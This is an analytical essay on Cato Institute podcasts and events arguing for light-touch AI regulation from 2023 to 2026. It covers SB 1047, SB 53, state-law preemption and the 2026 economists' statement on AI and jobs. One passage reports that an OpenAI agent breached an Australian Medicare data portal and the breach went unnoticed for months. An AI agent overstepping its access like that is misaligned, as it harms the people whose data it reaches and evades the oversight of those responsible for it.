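# Cato Institute podcasts and events against heavy AI regulation, 2023 to 2026

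## The recordings, their speakers and their dates

The Cato Institute is a libertarian think tank in Washington, D.C. Its stated purpose is to promote public policy based on "individual liberty, limited government, free markets and peaceful international relations". Much of its work is written, as studies, books and blog posts, but it also has a long-running podcast and holds regular public events. Since 2023 its scholars have used both to argue against heavy government regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). Cato asks the public for donations, and it publishes annual reports and a web page on its financials, funding and independence.

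Cato's scholars favour what they call light-touch regulation, which means relying on existing law and adding narrow new rules only where someone shows that a specific harm escapes it. They call the opposite heavy-handed regulation, meaning broad duties, licences or approvals that a government imposes on AI before anyone has shown harm. The second label is pejorative, and people who want such rules would be unlikely to choose it. Londono (2026) used both terms in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, contrasting an appetite in the new Congress for heavy-handed AI rules with the White House's preference for a light touch.

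In a July 2026 episode of the Cato Institute podcast, Cato economist Ryan Bourne compared American drug approval to proposals that would make AI companies convince a regulator that a model is safe before they release it. Both are examples of a precautionary approach, which restricts a technology until its developer shows that it is safe enough.

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Companies care about it because state AI laws can differ even when a company offers the same product nationwide, which critics call a patchwork. Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework* that a federal AI law would help consumers and industry only if it preempted state laws. In 2025, Congress considered a blunter proposal, a moratorium that would have barred states and localities from regulating AI for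 ten years.

### From a daily podcast to a weekly one

Cato's main podcast has had three names since 2023. For most of its run it was the *Cato Daily Podcast*, an informal conversation about the news hosted by Caleb O. Brown. Brown, who was also Cato's director of multimedia, made well over 4,000 episodes in nearly 18 years. In early 2025, episodes mostly ran between ten and twenty minutes. His farewell aired on April 22, 2025, according to the *Cato Podcast* episode list, and he left to head the Bluegrass Institute in Kentucky.

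Two months of reruns followed. On July 1, 2025, the show returned as the Cato Podcast, with new numbering and a new format of conversations between Cato's own scholars, at first with no regular host. Episodes came out about twice a week and commonly lasted half an hour or more. The list for these months, also under the Cato Institute's *Cato Podcast*, has four episodes wholly or partly about AI between July and October. By 2026 Bourne was hosting many of the conversations, though other scholars also hosted.

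The third name is the Cato Institute's *Cato Weekly Podcast*, which comes out on Tuesdays. Its numbering restarts from one, and Rikki Schlott, a Cato media fellow, hosts the first episode. Cato's listing doesn't give the date of the change, but the weekly show probably began in September. Episode 112 under the old name came out on July 30, 2026, and at two episodes a week, the 120th and last would fall in late August. Older episodes now appear under newer names on Cato's site and in podcast apps, so they are easy to misname.

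Cato also records policy forums and Capitol Hill briefings. The forums take place at Cato's building on Massachusetts Avenue, usually with outside speakers, and viewers can send in questions online. The briefings take place at Congress, and Cato held its AI briefing, with lunch, in the Rayburn House Office Building. Cato releases audio of both on a separate feed, the *Cato Event Podcast*. It also runs roundtables on emerging technology, but there are no public recordings of them. The R Street Institute, a think tank that has advertised one of these roundtables, describes it as off the record and open only to full-time congressional staff.

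### The dated list

If only a recording's release date is known, the table gives that date and marks the event date as unconfirmed. Speakers' affiliations are those they held at the time.

| Date | Title | Format | Host or moderator | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 29, 2023 | Can Congress Regulate Artificial Intelligence? | Cato Daily Podcast | Caleb O. Brown | Jennifer Huddleston (Cato); Matt Mittelsteadt (Mercatus Center) |
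| September 12, 2023 | Who's Leading on AI Policy? | Public event | Jennifer Huddleston | Adam Thierer (R Street Institute); Boniface de Champris (Computer and Communications Industry Association) |
| Released April 24, 2024; event day unconfirmed | AI: Artificial Intelligence + American Innovation | Capitol Hill briefing | None named | Pedro Domingos (University of Washington, emeritus); Jack Solowey and Jennifer J. Schulp (Cato) |
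| Released December 12, 2024; event day unconfirmed | Understanding AI and AI Policy in 2024 and Beyond | Policy forum | None named | Rep. Jay Obernolte (Republican, California); Mark MacCarthy (Brookings Institution) |
| March 5, 2025 | The White House's Confused & Chilling Message on AI Regulation | Cato Daily Podcast | Caleb O. Brown | Matt Mittelsteadt (affiliation that month unconfirmed) |
| June 25, 2025 | AI Policy Today and Beyond | Policy forum | Matt Mittelsteadt (Cato) | Rep. Rich McCormick (Republican, Georgia) |
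| Online by July 1, 2025; event day unconfirmed | What Is the Opportunity Cost of State AI Policy? | Policy forum | None named | Joshua Levine (Foundation for American Innovation); Tatiana Rice (Future of Privacy Forum) |
| July 8, 2025 | Misinformation in the Age of AI | Cato Podcast | None named | Jennifer Huddleston and David Inserra (Cato) |
| August 12, 2025 | From Risk to Innovation: Analyzing Trump's New AI Action Plan | Cato Podcast | None named | Jennifer Huddleston and Matt Mittelsteadt (Cato) |
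| September 25, 2025 | Doing It the Hard Way (AI in part) | Cato Podcast | None named | A panel of Cato scholars |
| October 21, 2025 | Feeding AI's Energy Appetite | Cato Podcast | None named | Travis Fisher and Jennifer Huddleston (Cato) |
| January 13, 2026 | Free Markets for Electricity (on power for data centres) | Cato Podcast | Travis Fisher | Glen Lyons (Advocates for Consumer Regulated Electricity) |
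| Early 2026; day unconfirmed | Section 230 and emerging content moderation strategies and AI | Panel at a day-long event | None named | None named |
| March 12, 2026 | Anthropic, Albany, and the AI Backlash | Cato Podcast | Ryan Bourne | Jennifer Huddleston (Cato) |
| About June 30, 2026; unconfirmed | The Dangerous Push to Tax AI | Cato Podcast | None named | Adam Michel (Cato); Daniel Bunn (Tax Foundation) |
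| July 30, 2026 | AI: Must We Act Now? | Cato Podcast | Ryan Bourne | John H. Cochrane (Hoover Institution; adjunct scholar at Cato) |
| Scheduled for November 12, 2026 | Disrupting Politics (AI in part) | Public event | Jennifer Huddleston credited | None named |

Cato's pages for the Domingos briefing and the Obernolte forum don't give the day. The podcast app Metacast (2024) lists the briefing's audio, *AI: Artificial Intelligence + American Innovation*, as released on April 24, so the briefing took place on or before that day. For the forum, Metacast's *Understanding AI and AI Policy in 2024 and Beyond* (2024) gives a release date of December 12. The June 30 date for the tax episode, number 103, is an estimate that assumes two episodes a week. Counting forward from the dated spring episodes or back from July 30 gives the same result. Cato last revised its page for Huddleston (2026), in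 *Disrupting Politics*, in mid-October, four weeks before the event, so the entry describes only what was planned.

Cato's pages also give incomplete information about its own people. The event page for the Cato Institute's *AI: Artificial Intelligence + American Innovation* lists two Cato participants by job title only. According to the matching recording page, they were Solowey, a policy analyst, and Schulp, the director of financial regulation studies, both at Cato's Center for Monetary and Financial Alternatives. The missing names for the Obernolte forum can't be filled in this way. The Cato Institute's *Understanding AI and AI Policy in 2024 and Beyond* was advertised as an opening conversation with Obernolte, then a co-chair of the House task force on AI, followed by a panel of policy experts, but MacCarthy is the only other person Cato lists. For the forum on state laws, the Cato Institute's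 *What Is the Opportunity Cost of State AI Policy?*, Cato names its two outside guests but nobody from its own staff. The McCormick event page has no portrait of Mittelsteadt, but the announcement, the Cato Institute's *Fireside Chat* (2025), lists him as leading the conversation.

Other AI recordings probably exist. Brown's show put out more than 200 episodes a year, so a count of one AI episode from 2023 and none from 2024 is probably too low. The record is firmer for January 2 to April 22, 2025, when only the March 5 episode had AI in its title. None of the eight episodes that followed Cochrane's in August 2026 was about AI. Schlott (2026) returned to the subject in a September 29 blog post, *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, which expressed suspicion of issues on which everyone suddenly becomes "very populist and passionate".

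The topics follow the news closely. In 2023 the speakers discussed what Congress might do and how American proposals compared with the European Union's. The 2024 briefing covered President Biden's executive order on AI. Brown and Mittelsteadt's episode of March 2025 responded to remarks by Vice President J.D. Vance in Europe, which the Cato Institute's *The White House's Confused & Chilling Message on AI Regulation* called a threat to speech and trade. McCormick visited while Congress was considering the moratorium. In March 2026 Bourne and Huddleston discussed a New York proposal on chatbot advice and a dispute between the federal government and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In July Cochrane criticised a statement on AI and jobs. Bourne noted in *That Economists' Statement About AI* that prominent economists had issued it the week before.

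### The people who recur

Huddleston appears most often. Cato names her in six of the recordings and also credits her with the November 2026 event. She is a lawyer by training and studies how technology interacts with the administrative state, meaning the federal agencies that write and enforce rules. The Cato Institute's *Jennifer Huddleston* says her subjects include AI, antitrust, online speech and data privacy. She has also testified on these matters. The witness list of the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024) includes her as a technology policy research fellow at Cato. It also includes Thierer, then a resident senior fellow at R Street, who had been her guest the previous September. By August 2025 she was Cato's senior fellow in technology policy.

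Mittelsteadt appears in four recordings. His background is more technical: he worked in healthcare IT and holds a master's degree in cybersecurity. When he and Huddleston spoke in May 2023, the Cato Institute's *Can Congress Regulate Artificial Intelligence?* introduced him as a guest from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. He worked there on the design of AI regulation, cybersecurity and AI talent, according to the Mercatus Center's *Matt Mittelsteadt*. He later joined Cato as a research fellow in technology policy, though the month is uncertain. Cato gave no affiliation for him on the March 2025 episode but was calling him its research fellow by June 17. He and Huddleston were therefore colleagues when they spoke again in August 2025. The Cato Institute's *Matt Mittelsteadt* now lists him as a former fellow.

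Bourne and Cochrane come to AI from economics. Bourne holds Cato's chair for the public understanding of economics. Cochrane is a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, a research institution at Stanford University, and writes a blog called The Grumpy Economist. He is also an adjunct scholar at Cato, so he, too, was not entirely an outside voice. The forums had a somewhat wider range of speakers. MacCarthy came from Brookings and Rice from a privacy organisation, although both members of Congress who came to discuss AI policy were Republicans. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, spoke at the 2026 event on Section 230, the 1996 law he co-wrote that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

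### Transcripts

The Cochrane episode appears to be the only one with a published transcript. Cato warns that the software-generated text may contain errors and tells readers to check quotations against the audio. The Cato Institute's *Anthropic, Albany, and the AI Backlash* (2026) gives a short description of the March 2026 conversation and the speakers' titles. The other episodes have similarly brief descriptions.

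Thierer, who took part in the September 2023 event, wrote about it the same day for the Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog. His account lists fourteen questions that the panel discussed. One was whether the law should treat AI innovators as "guilty until proven innocent" of certain risks, which is how opponents of the precautionary approach tend to describe it. Thierer did not record who gave which answer.

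Cato attached reading lists of the speakers' own articles to several episodes. The August 2025 lists include two blog posts by Mittelsteadt, one from June 24 on the safety risks of a patchwork of state AI laws and one from July 28 on the AI Action Plan. Such articles are firm evidence of what speakers thought in the weeks around a recording, but not of what they said in it.

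## The case for light-touch regulation

Cato's case against broad AI rules rests on four premises:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology that people already use widely, so a broad rule will reach far beyond the products that worry legislators.
2. Existing law on fraud, discrimination and defective products covers much of what people fear.
3. Early rules block benefits that nobody can count in advance, and they favour large firms, which can best afford to comply.
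4. Officials know too little about where the technology is going to steer it.

Someone who accepts all four claims will favour light-touch regulation. No known recording sets out the argument in this form. Most of the detail comes from Huddleston's statements to Congress, but the best source on what officials know is Cochrane's July 2026 episode.

### A technology people already use

Most people had used AI for years before ChatGPT made it famous in late 2022. In *AI, Elections & Democracy*, a statement to a Senate forum, Huddleston (2023) cited talk-to-text on phones and auto-complete in email. Her testimony to the House Oversight Committee the following March added credit card fraud detection and tools for fighting wildfires. She made the same point on the Human Progress podcast, probably in late 2023, by asking the host, her Cato colleague Chelsea Follett, how often she used AI. Follett,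 thinking of ChatGPT, said every few days but suspected she used AI more often than that. Huddleston replied that search engines, maps and suggested email replies use it too.

A law has to define what it covers. In her Senate statement, Huddleston considered a proposal to put warning labels on all election material made with generative AI. She argued that, under many definitions, even an advertisement that only used a filter on an image would need the label. Voters would see so many labels that they would stop reading them.

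That is a good argument against loose definitions, but a weaker one against rules that apply only to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered only the largest models, not auto-complete.

Judging by their publicity, Cato's two AI events of 2024 started from the same premise. For the Domingos briefing, Cato promised a discussion ranging from data privacy to elections and finance, and argued that even a transformative technology did not justify abandoning long-standing policy principles. It promoted the Obernolte forum by citing uses of AI in medicine and disaster response, and asked what legislators could learn from earlier general-purpose technologies. MacCarthy, the Brookings scholar at the forum, may well have argued the other side, but there appears to be no public record of his remarks.

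### Existing law first

In her Senate statement, Huddleston proposed asking two questions before writing any new rule: where does the harm occur, and does existing law already address it? She expected that in many cases the harm would come from a person misusing a tool. On this view, stealing money with a cloned voice is fraud regardless of the software used. For problems short of a crime, she preferred social norms and company policies, citing Google's decision to require disclosure of AI in political advertisements.

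The test leaves room for new rules, since the answer to the second question will sometimes be no. Its weakness is that existing law mostly applies after the harm is done, and only once someone has identified who is responsible and can prove the case. Company policies have a different drawback, since the company can drop them.

In her House testimony, Huddleston applied this thinking to President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required developers to notify the government about AI systems it deemed high-risk and to submit them to "red teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a law meant for national security emergencies. Huddleston objected that the order moved the country towards a system of permissions, and that Congress, which was still debating the subject, should make such decisions. The second objection, which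 she also addressed to the order's supporters, would apply even if the testing were a good idea.

Most of the panel leaned toward her position. The hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) lists Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute alongside her, and Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings as the minority party's witness.

### Lost benefits, large firms and Europe

In its description of the May 2023 episode, the Cato Institute did little more than ask what people give up in any attempt to regulate AI development. Huddleston later told the House that nobody can say, because entrepreneurs haven't yet thought of many of AI's uses. She did offer one estimate, that AI could raise productivity by 1.5 percent a year and add $7 trillion to global GDP over a decade. In a footnote, she cited an essay by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who presented such figures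 as optimistic forecasts from Goldman Sachs.

The history of the internet shows that unknown benefits are real, but they are hard to weigh in a decision. The argument from unknown benefits applies to every rule, whether a company needs an afternoon or a year to comply. It justifies general caution about regulating, but legislators can't use it to decide which proposals are light enough to accept.

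Huddleston thinks new products restrain a dominant company better than regulators do. She reminded Follett that commentators had once worried about the dominance of Myspace, Yahoo and AOL. Broad rules could hinder the next challenger by adding costs that an established company can absorb more easily.

Europe is the usual warning. In July 2023 Huddleston contrasted American policy with the European Union's, which in her account, as the Cato Institute reproduced it, relied more on regulation and a kind of permission. The September 2023 event with Thierer and de Champris took up the comparison in detail. Thierer's outline for the Technology Liberation Front includes these subjects:

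- How the EU AI Act would work in practice. The Act is a "horizontal" law, with one framework for AI in every sector. "Vertical" regulation leaves medical AI to the medical regulator, financial AI to the financial one, and so on.
- What the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, had achieved.
- The "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU rules worldwide because running one version of a product is cheaper than running several.
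- Whether licensing AI, so that developers need a government's permission, is a good idea and how it could work.

Cato's two guests had similar backgrounds. Two days later, Thierer joined a more mixed panel. According to the Brookings Institution's *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), he sat with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Gillian Hadfield, who directed a technology institute. The moderator was Anton Korinek, an economist who later helped organise the 2026 statement that Cochrane attacked.

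De Champris works for the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include some of the biggest technology companies and which has generally pressed for lighter European rules. This complicates the claim about large firms, because they may cope with compliance better than small ones and still prefer to avoid it.

Timing is a larger problem for the comparison. In its publicity for the 2024 forum, Cato cited Europe as proof that the wrong policy could keep useful products from people. But the AI Act entered into force only in August 2024, and its first obligations took effect in February 2025. Speakers in 2023 and 2024 could draw on about six years of the GDPR but could only predict the AI Act's effects.

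### The economists' statement

*We Must Act Now*, the statement that Bourne and Cochrane discussed, came out on July 13, 2026, 17 days before their episode. Axios printed the full text in *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*. According to the statement, AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, which could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The risks include large-scale job displacement, and the opportunities include major gains in living standards. The statement therefore calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand the economics and build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people.

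The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's press release, *We Must Act Now* (2026), names four organisers: Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Korinek of the University of Virginia, and Tom Cunningham of METR, which evaluates AI models. More than 200 people signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates, and within days nearly 2,000 had. They ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen and Niall Ferguson on the right. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Google's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic also signed, though Silicon Canals notes that they did so as individuals. Korinek was on leave to run a research group at Anthropic on the economics of transformative AI, according to *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (Buie-Moltz, 2026).

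The text is vague, which is why so many people could agree to it. The Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz signed it but told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that it was too weak because it gave the government no principle to follow. Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, signed only after helping to revise it. He has argued for years that AI should complement workers, and he regards the pursuit of human-level general AI as a plan to displace them.

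### Cochrane's objections

Cochrane expects AI to matter, and told Bourne he hoped it would be a defining technology of the age, as the steam engine was in the 1830s, although he was so far only a light user. But he disputes the alarm about jobs and the call to steer the technology.

On jobs, he argued from history that printing, steam and tractors all put people out of work, and those people found other things to do. When Bourne asked him to explain the mechanism, he said that a job is a bundle of tasks, so automating some of them leaves a worker more time for the rest. Cheaper production also lets a firm sell more, which can raise employment even when each item takes less labour. AI might also let people start companies with fewer staff, because software could handle legal work and personnel. His main example was British textiles in the early 1800s, where skilled weavers lost wages while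 total employment in the industry grew.

He said 70 percent of Americans worked on farms in 1900, but the share was about 40 percent. His argument still holds, because farm work did shrink to a tiny share of employment without causing permanent mass unemployment.

Bourne asked whether this time might be different, since employment had apparently fallen among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Cochrane said it might be, but he called the evidence anecdotal, suggested that many graduates had studied the wrong subjects, and pointed to an unemployment rate of 4.1 percent. He saw no reason to act before effects appeared in the statistics.

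Cochrane objected to steering because officials don't know where AI is going and somebody has to decide what "benefits society" means. In his experience, governments mostly slow new technology down to protect people who benefit from the old, as when taxi firms fought Uber. He blamed vague fears for holding back nuclear power and, in Europe, genetically modified crops. Bourne worried about the word "complements", because much long-run productivity growth comes from machines replacing labour and a policy of avoiding replacement would give up some of that growth. Bourne also gave a counterexample, the government's advance orders for mRNA vaccines. Cochrane accepted it and also credited governments with some good basic research.

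Bourne then raised approval before release, which he compared with drug regulation. At least two signatories, whom he declined to name, favoured it for frontier models. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a similar idea the day after the statement. Guggenheim reported that Hassabis wanted testing to be voluntary at first and later a condition of release in the United States. Cochrane replied that, under the standard economic test, supporters of a regulation should identify a market failure, show that the rule would correct it, and consider how the regulator might fail. He thought the signatories had skipped the first step, and he expected a regulator with power over chatbots to use it for censorship.

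Bourne asked why people at AI companies would sign the statement. Cochrane suggested that talk of powerful AI helps attract investors. He also noted that a company may spend $100 billion on a model that stays competitive for about six months, and would welcome rules that kept rivals out. That incentive is a reason to examine the companies' proposals closely, but it is weaker as an objection to the statement, which doesn't mention licences.

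Cochrane was harsher about an executive order by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, which called for a review of early signs of disruption and suggested remedies such as worker-owned firms and subsidised jobs. He considered these to be 1930s ideas whose supporters wanted a new excuse for them. He argued that protecting existing jobs makes employers slower to hire, which hurts people who need to move to new ones. He was equally doubtful of optimists who want to count on AI growth to repair the federal budget or justify lower interest rates.

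### What a signatory could reply

A signatory could accept most of Cochrane's history and disagree about speed, as Korinek did in the press release. He argued that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. Total employment in the weavers' trade grew, but that was little comfort to weavers whose wages had fallen, and a faster transition could put many more people in that position at once.

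Newer figures give this reply some support. Two weeks after the episode, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, updated the payroll study Bourne had alluded to. They found no economy-wide displacement, as Cochrane would expect. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work, up from a 15 percent gap a year earlier. The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, which doesn't quite fit Cochrane's description of workers losing one job and finding another.

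The study doesn't show that AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that the gap shrinks when they account for education, and that some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use. The first point gives some support to Cochrane's remark about graduates. Researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, but the Yale Budget Lab, quoted in Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet*, found no connection between AI use and changes in employment. The meaning of "exposed" is also in dispute. *‘We are driving in the fog’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an analysis of five ways to measure exposure, whose results varied most for the jobs that people consider most at risk.

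The signatory would next argue that acting need not mean restricting AI. Brynjolfsson has named better data as one of his highest priorities. Platformer also collected proposals from labour specialists for wage insurance, better unemployment benefits and help with moving to a new job. None of these requires an official to predict what AI will do, and most would make it easier for workers to change jobs, which is what Cochrane wants. The signatory could also cite a market failure, since labour statistics are useful to everyone and private firms therefore have little reason to pay for enough of them. Cochrane was unfair to summarise the statement as a plea for research subsidies, because it contains no request for money.

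The reply is much weaker on steering. Noah Smith, who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, declined to sign because he didn't want to endorse policies the organisers hadn't yet specified. He also argued that steering can't work, since inventors can't tell in advance whether a technology will replace workers or help them. He gave the example of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who predicted the end of human radiologists shortly before a boom in hiring them. Henderson, in *This is something*, accepted the statement's first two points but also objected to the word "steer". If the signatories had asked only for data and insurance, Cochrane would have had far less to criticise.

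### Handling harms as they appear

Cochrane's advice to react in real time assumes that people will notice a problem soon and that the damage in the meantime will be bearable. This is fairly plausible for jobs, because hiring changes over months and payroll data can reveal those changes if someone collects it.

Cochrane's own analogy was aviation, where people fixed problems as they found them. Early flights carried few passengers, and crashes were obvious. Congress began to require licences for pilots and certificates for aircraft in 1926, 23 years after the Wright brothers first flew. So waiting worked reasonably well, but Congress eventually imposed the kind of prior approval that Cochrane opposes for AI.

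Some AI failures are harder to see. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computer systems with little supervision, breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's November 2026 report, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

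Existing law may well have covered the breach, but for about three months the Australian government had no chance to apply it. The case is also hard to fit to the first of Huddleston's two questions, because the agent itself did the harm and there may have been no malicious user. It is a good argument for requiring such incidents to be reported quickly. That would be a narrow rule for a demonstrated gap, and Cato's scholars could support it without giving up their general position. The case is a weaker argument for licensing, because the damage was small and a test before release might have missed the problem.

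Smith similarly thinks that inaction may be the best policy on jobs, but he calls AI a very severe security threat that requires action. Cochrane ranked unknown dangers and cybersecurity above job losses but recommended the same patience for all three.

### Catastrophic risk and open models

Patience in regulating AI is hardest to defend where a single failure could be catastrophic. Huddleston appears to have made no public statement in autumn 2026 about such failures, or about open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Her earlier remarks show only a general attitude. In 2024 she warned the House against regulating away harmless uses in a rush to address worst-case scenarios, and she complained to Follett that talk of AI doomsday drew attention from ordinary applications. She did not say in either remark how likely a catastrophe is.

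Others who favour light regulation have been more specific. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* concedes that open models carry risks, but asks whether restricting access to one provider controls a dangerous capability or only determines who can easily use it. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* would spread responsibility for prevention among many parties, including companies that fix software vulnerabilities and suppliers of the materials for dangerous weapons. It is unclear whether Huddleston agrees with either paper.

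The advice to wait is also hardest to defend for open models. A company that finds a fault in a model on its own servers can withdraw the model the same day. But once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy, so any later remedy has to apply to the users or to the systems they might attack.

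## SB 1047, state AI laws and federal preemption

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed at the catastrophic failures for which waiting to regulate is hardest to defend. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, called it "light-touch", according to Fortune (2024), but many of its opponents saw it as the opposite. The bill's text is a better guide to how strict it was than either description.

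### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. A company that further trained a covered model became responsible for the new version if that training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From January 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but not the dollar amounts.

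The developer of a covered model would have had to:

- write a safety and security protocol before training, follow it, and give the state attorney general a copy;
- keep the ability to shut the model down promptly and completely;
- take reasonable care to prevent an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and hold the model back if such a risk remained;
- hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2026;
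- report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* summarises critical harm as mass casualties or comparably grave harm to public safety. The bill's examples included a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, so a developer that had taken sensible precautions would not have broken the law merely because something went wrong.

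The attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules. If a violation injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the cost threshold, the maximum would have been about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat.

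Wiener had softened the bill in August 2024 by dropping a proposed state office for frontier models and the penalty for perjury, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Assembly then passed the bill 48 to 16, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

### The objections beside the text

No Cato recording is known to discuss SB 1047. The Obernolte forum is the most likely to mention it, because Cato released the audio about ten weeks after the veto, but there is no public transcript. Cato's most direct written criticism of the bill appears to be a passing remark in *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation*, which Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation wrote for Cato in June 2025. Levine argued that complex oversight rules favour large firms, which have lawyers and compliance staff, over start-ups and open-source developers. He added that many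 people in technology had opposed SB 1047 for these reasons.

The point about start-ups doesn't match the bill's terms well. A company that spent less than $100 million training a model, or less than $10 million adapting one, would have had no duties as a developer. The bill might still have affected it indirectly if its supplier raised prices or restricted access. OpenAI, which could easily have afforded the legal costs, also opposed the bill and warned that businesses might leave California.

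The point about open models is stronger. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that nobody would want to build on a model that its developer might have to switch off. But an amendment limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), so developers would not have needed a way to disable copies on other people's machines. The duty of reasonable care, however, also covered versions that other people had adapted, and a developer can't add safeguards to weights that people have already downloaded. For a sufficiently dangerous model, reasonable care might therefore have meant never publishing the weights, which supporters of open models feared and many supporters of the bill would have wanted.

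Nathan Calvin, who helped shape SB 1047, defended it as "a pretty modest bill in a lot of ways" on the 80,000 Hours episode *Nathan Calvin on California's AI bill SB 1047* (2024). He thought some companies had drawn the wrong lesson from Section 230 and seemed to assume that nobody could sue them over software. He said the common law has no such exemption.

That is close to Cato's own preference for existing law. SB 1047 would mainly have added to existing law by requiring a protocol and an audit before anyone was hurt. It would also have settled when a product built on someone else's model becomes a separate product, which Levine's paper left open. The answer would have depended on how much computing power the second company had used and what it had paid for it.

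Critics objected to the bill's computing threshold for almost opposite reasons. The R Street Institute argued that the bill treated building powerful systems as inherently risky, when policy should address harmful uses. Newsom argued in his veto letter, quoted in GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*, that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill would have missed them.

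Newsom's objection has some merit. The state agency could not have changed the threshold before 2027, so until then the bill would not have covered a dangerous model trained with less computing power. But this gives little support to R Street's argument, because a threshold that misses dangerous models may be a reason to test what models can do instead of counting the operations used to train them.

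California's next attempt, SB 53, was much narrower. It requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Center Forward (2026). Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It does not require a shutdown capability or outside audits, and it does not ban the release of dangerous models. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) called its approach "very light-touch". SB 53 also counts computing used in later fine-tuning, but it kept the 10^26 threshold, so Newsom's complaint about smaller models still applies.

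### The patchwork argument

Calvin suspected that some opponents feared the precedent more than the bill, because other states might copy California. Cato's fullest account of that worry is a late 2025 post, probably by Huddleston. States pass different laws, but a company usually wants to offer one product nationwide. It can work out each state's requirements, which costs a small company proportionately more, or it can build the product to the strictest state's rules. If those rules are too onerous, it may not offer the product anywhere in the country. One state's legislators then decide what people in the other 49 can use. Levine called this the "Sacramento Effect", a play on the Brussels Effect.

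These complaints partly conflict, because a company that follows the strictest state's rule everywhere doesn't need fifty versions of its product, and no one state governs the rest if the company adapts to each state's law. The strength of the complaints depends largely on whether a company can vary its product cheaply. It can show a notice only to users in Illinois, but it can't train a large model differently for each state. The argument is therefore strongest against laws on model development, which the Cato post also describes as the most troubling kind.

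The post counts more than 1,000 state AI bills and more than 160 laws, but such totals exaggerate the burden because they include measures that few companies would find hard to comply with, such as those creating study commissions. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, cite a count of 107 laws that states passed in 2024. Sixteen states set up bodies to study AI, and fifteen created programmes to fund research. Another 22 restricted AI-generated child abuse material or sexual images made without consent.

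### What the patchwork costs

The Cato Institute scheduled a forum to accompany Levine's paper for Thursday, June 12, 2025, two days after publication. It listed Levine, Huddleston, Mittelsteadt and Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum as speakers. The recording lasts almost an hour, according to Cato's podcast listing, but there is no known written record of Rice's answer to Levine.

Levine used "opportunity cost" in the economist's sense of what people give up by choosing one course over another. For AI laws, that includes products that never get built and money spent on compliance. He didn't estimate either for state AI laws. His figures were forecasts that AI could raise global GDP by 2 to 10 percent within a few years, and comparisons with Europe. For example, the seven largest American technology firms are worth 20 times as much as the seven largest in the EU.

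Levine considered European regulation a key cause of that gap, but the comparison can't separate its effect from differences in capital markets, languages and other factors. It is also an odd argument against a patchwork of state laws, because the GDPR and the AI Act apply across the whole EU. If they helped cause the gap, uniform rules can be harmful too.

Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a lobbying group, cited a Common Sense Institute projection that Colorado's 2024 AI law would cost the state 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output. This projection can no longer be checked against the original law, because Colorado revised key provisions shortly before the planned start date of June 30, 2026 (Djuric, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence legislative efforts increase across the US*).

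### One product in three states

A small company could sell employers in Texas, Illinois and Colorado a program that ranks job applicants, and the program could rank women lower without anyone intending it.

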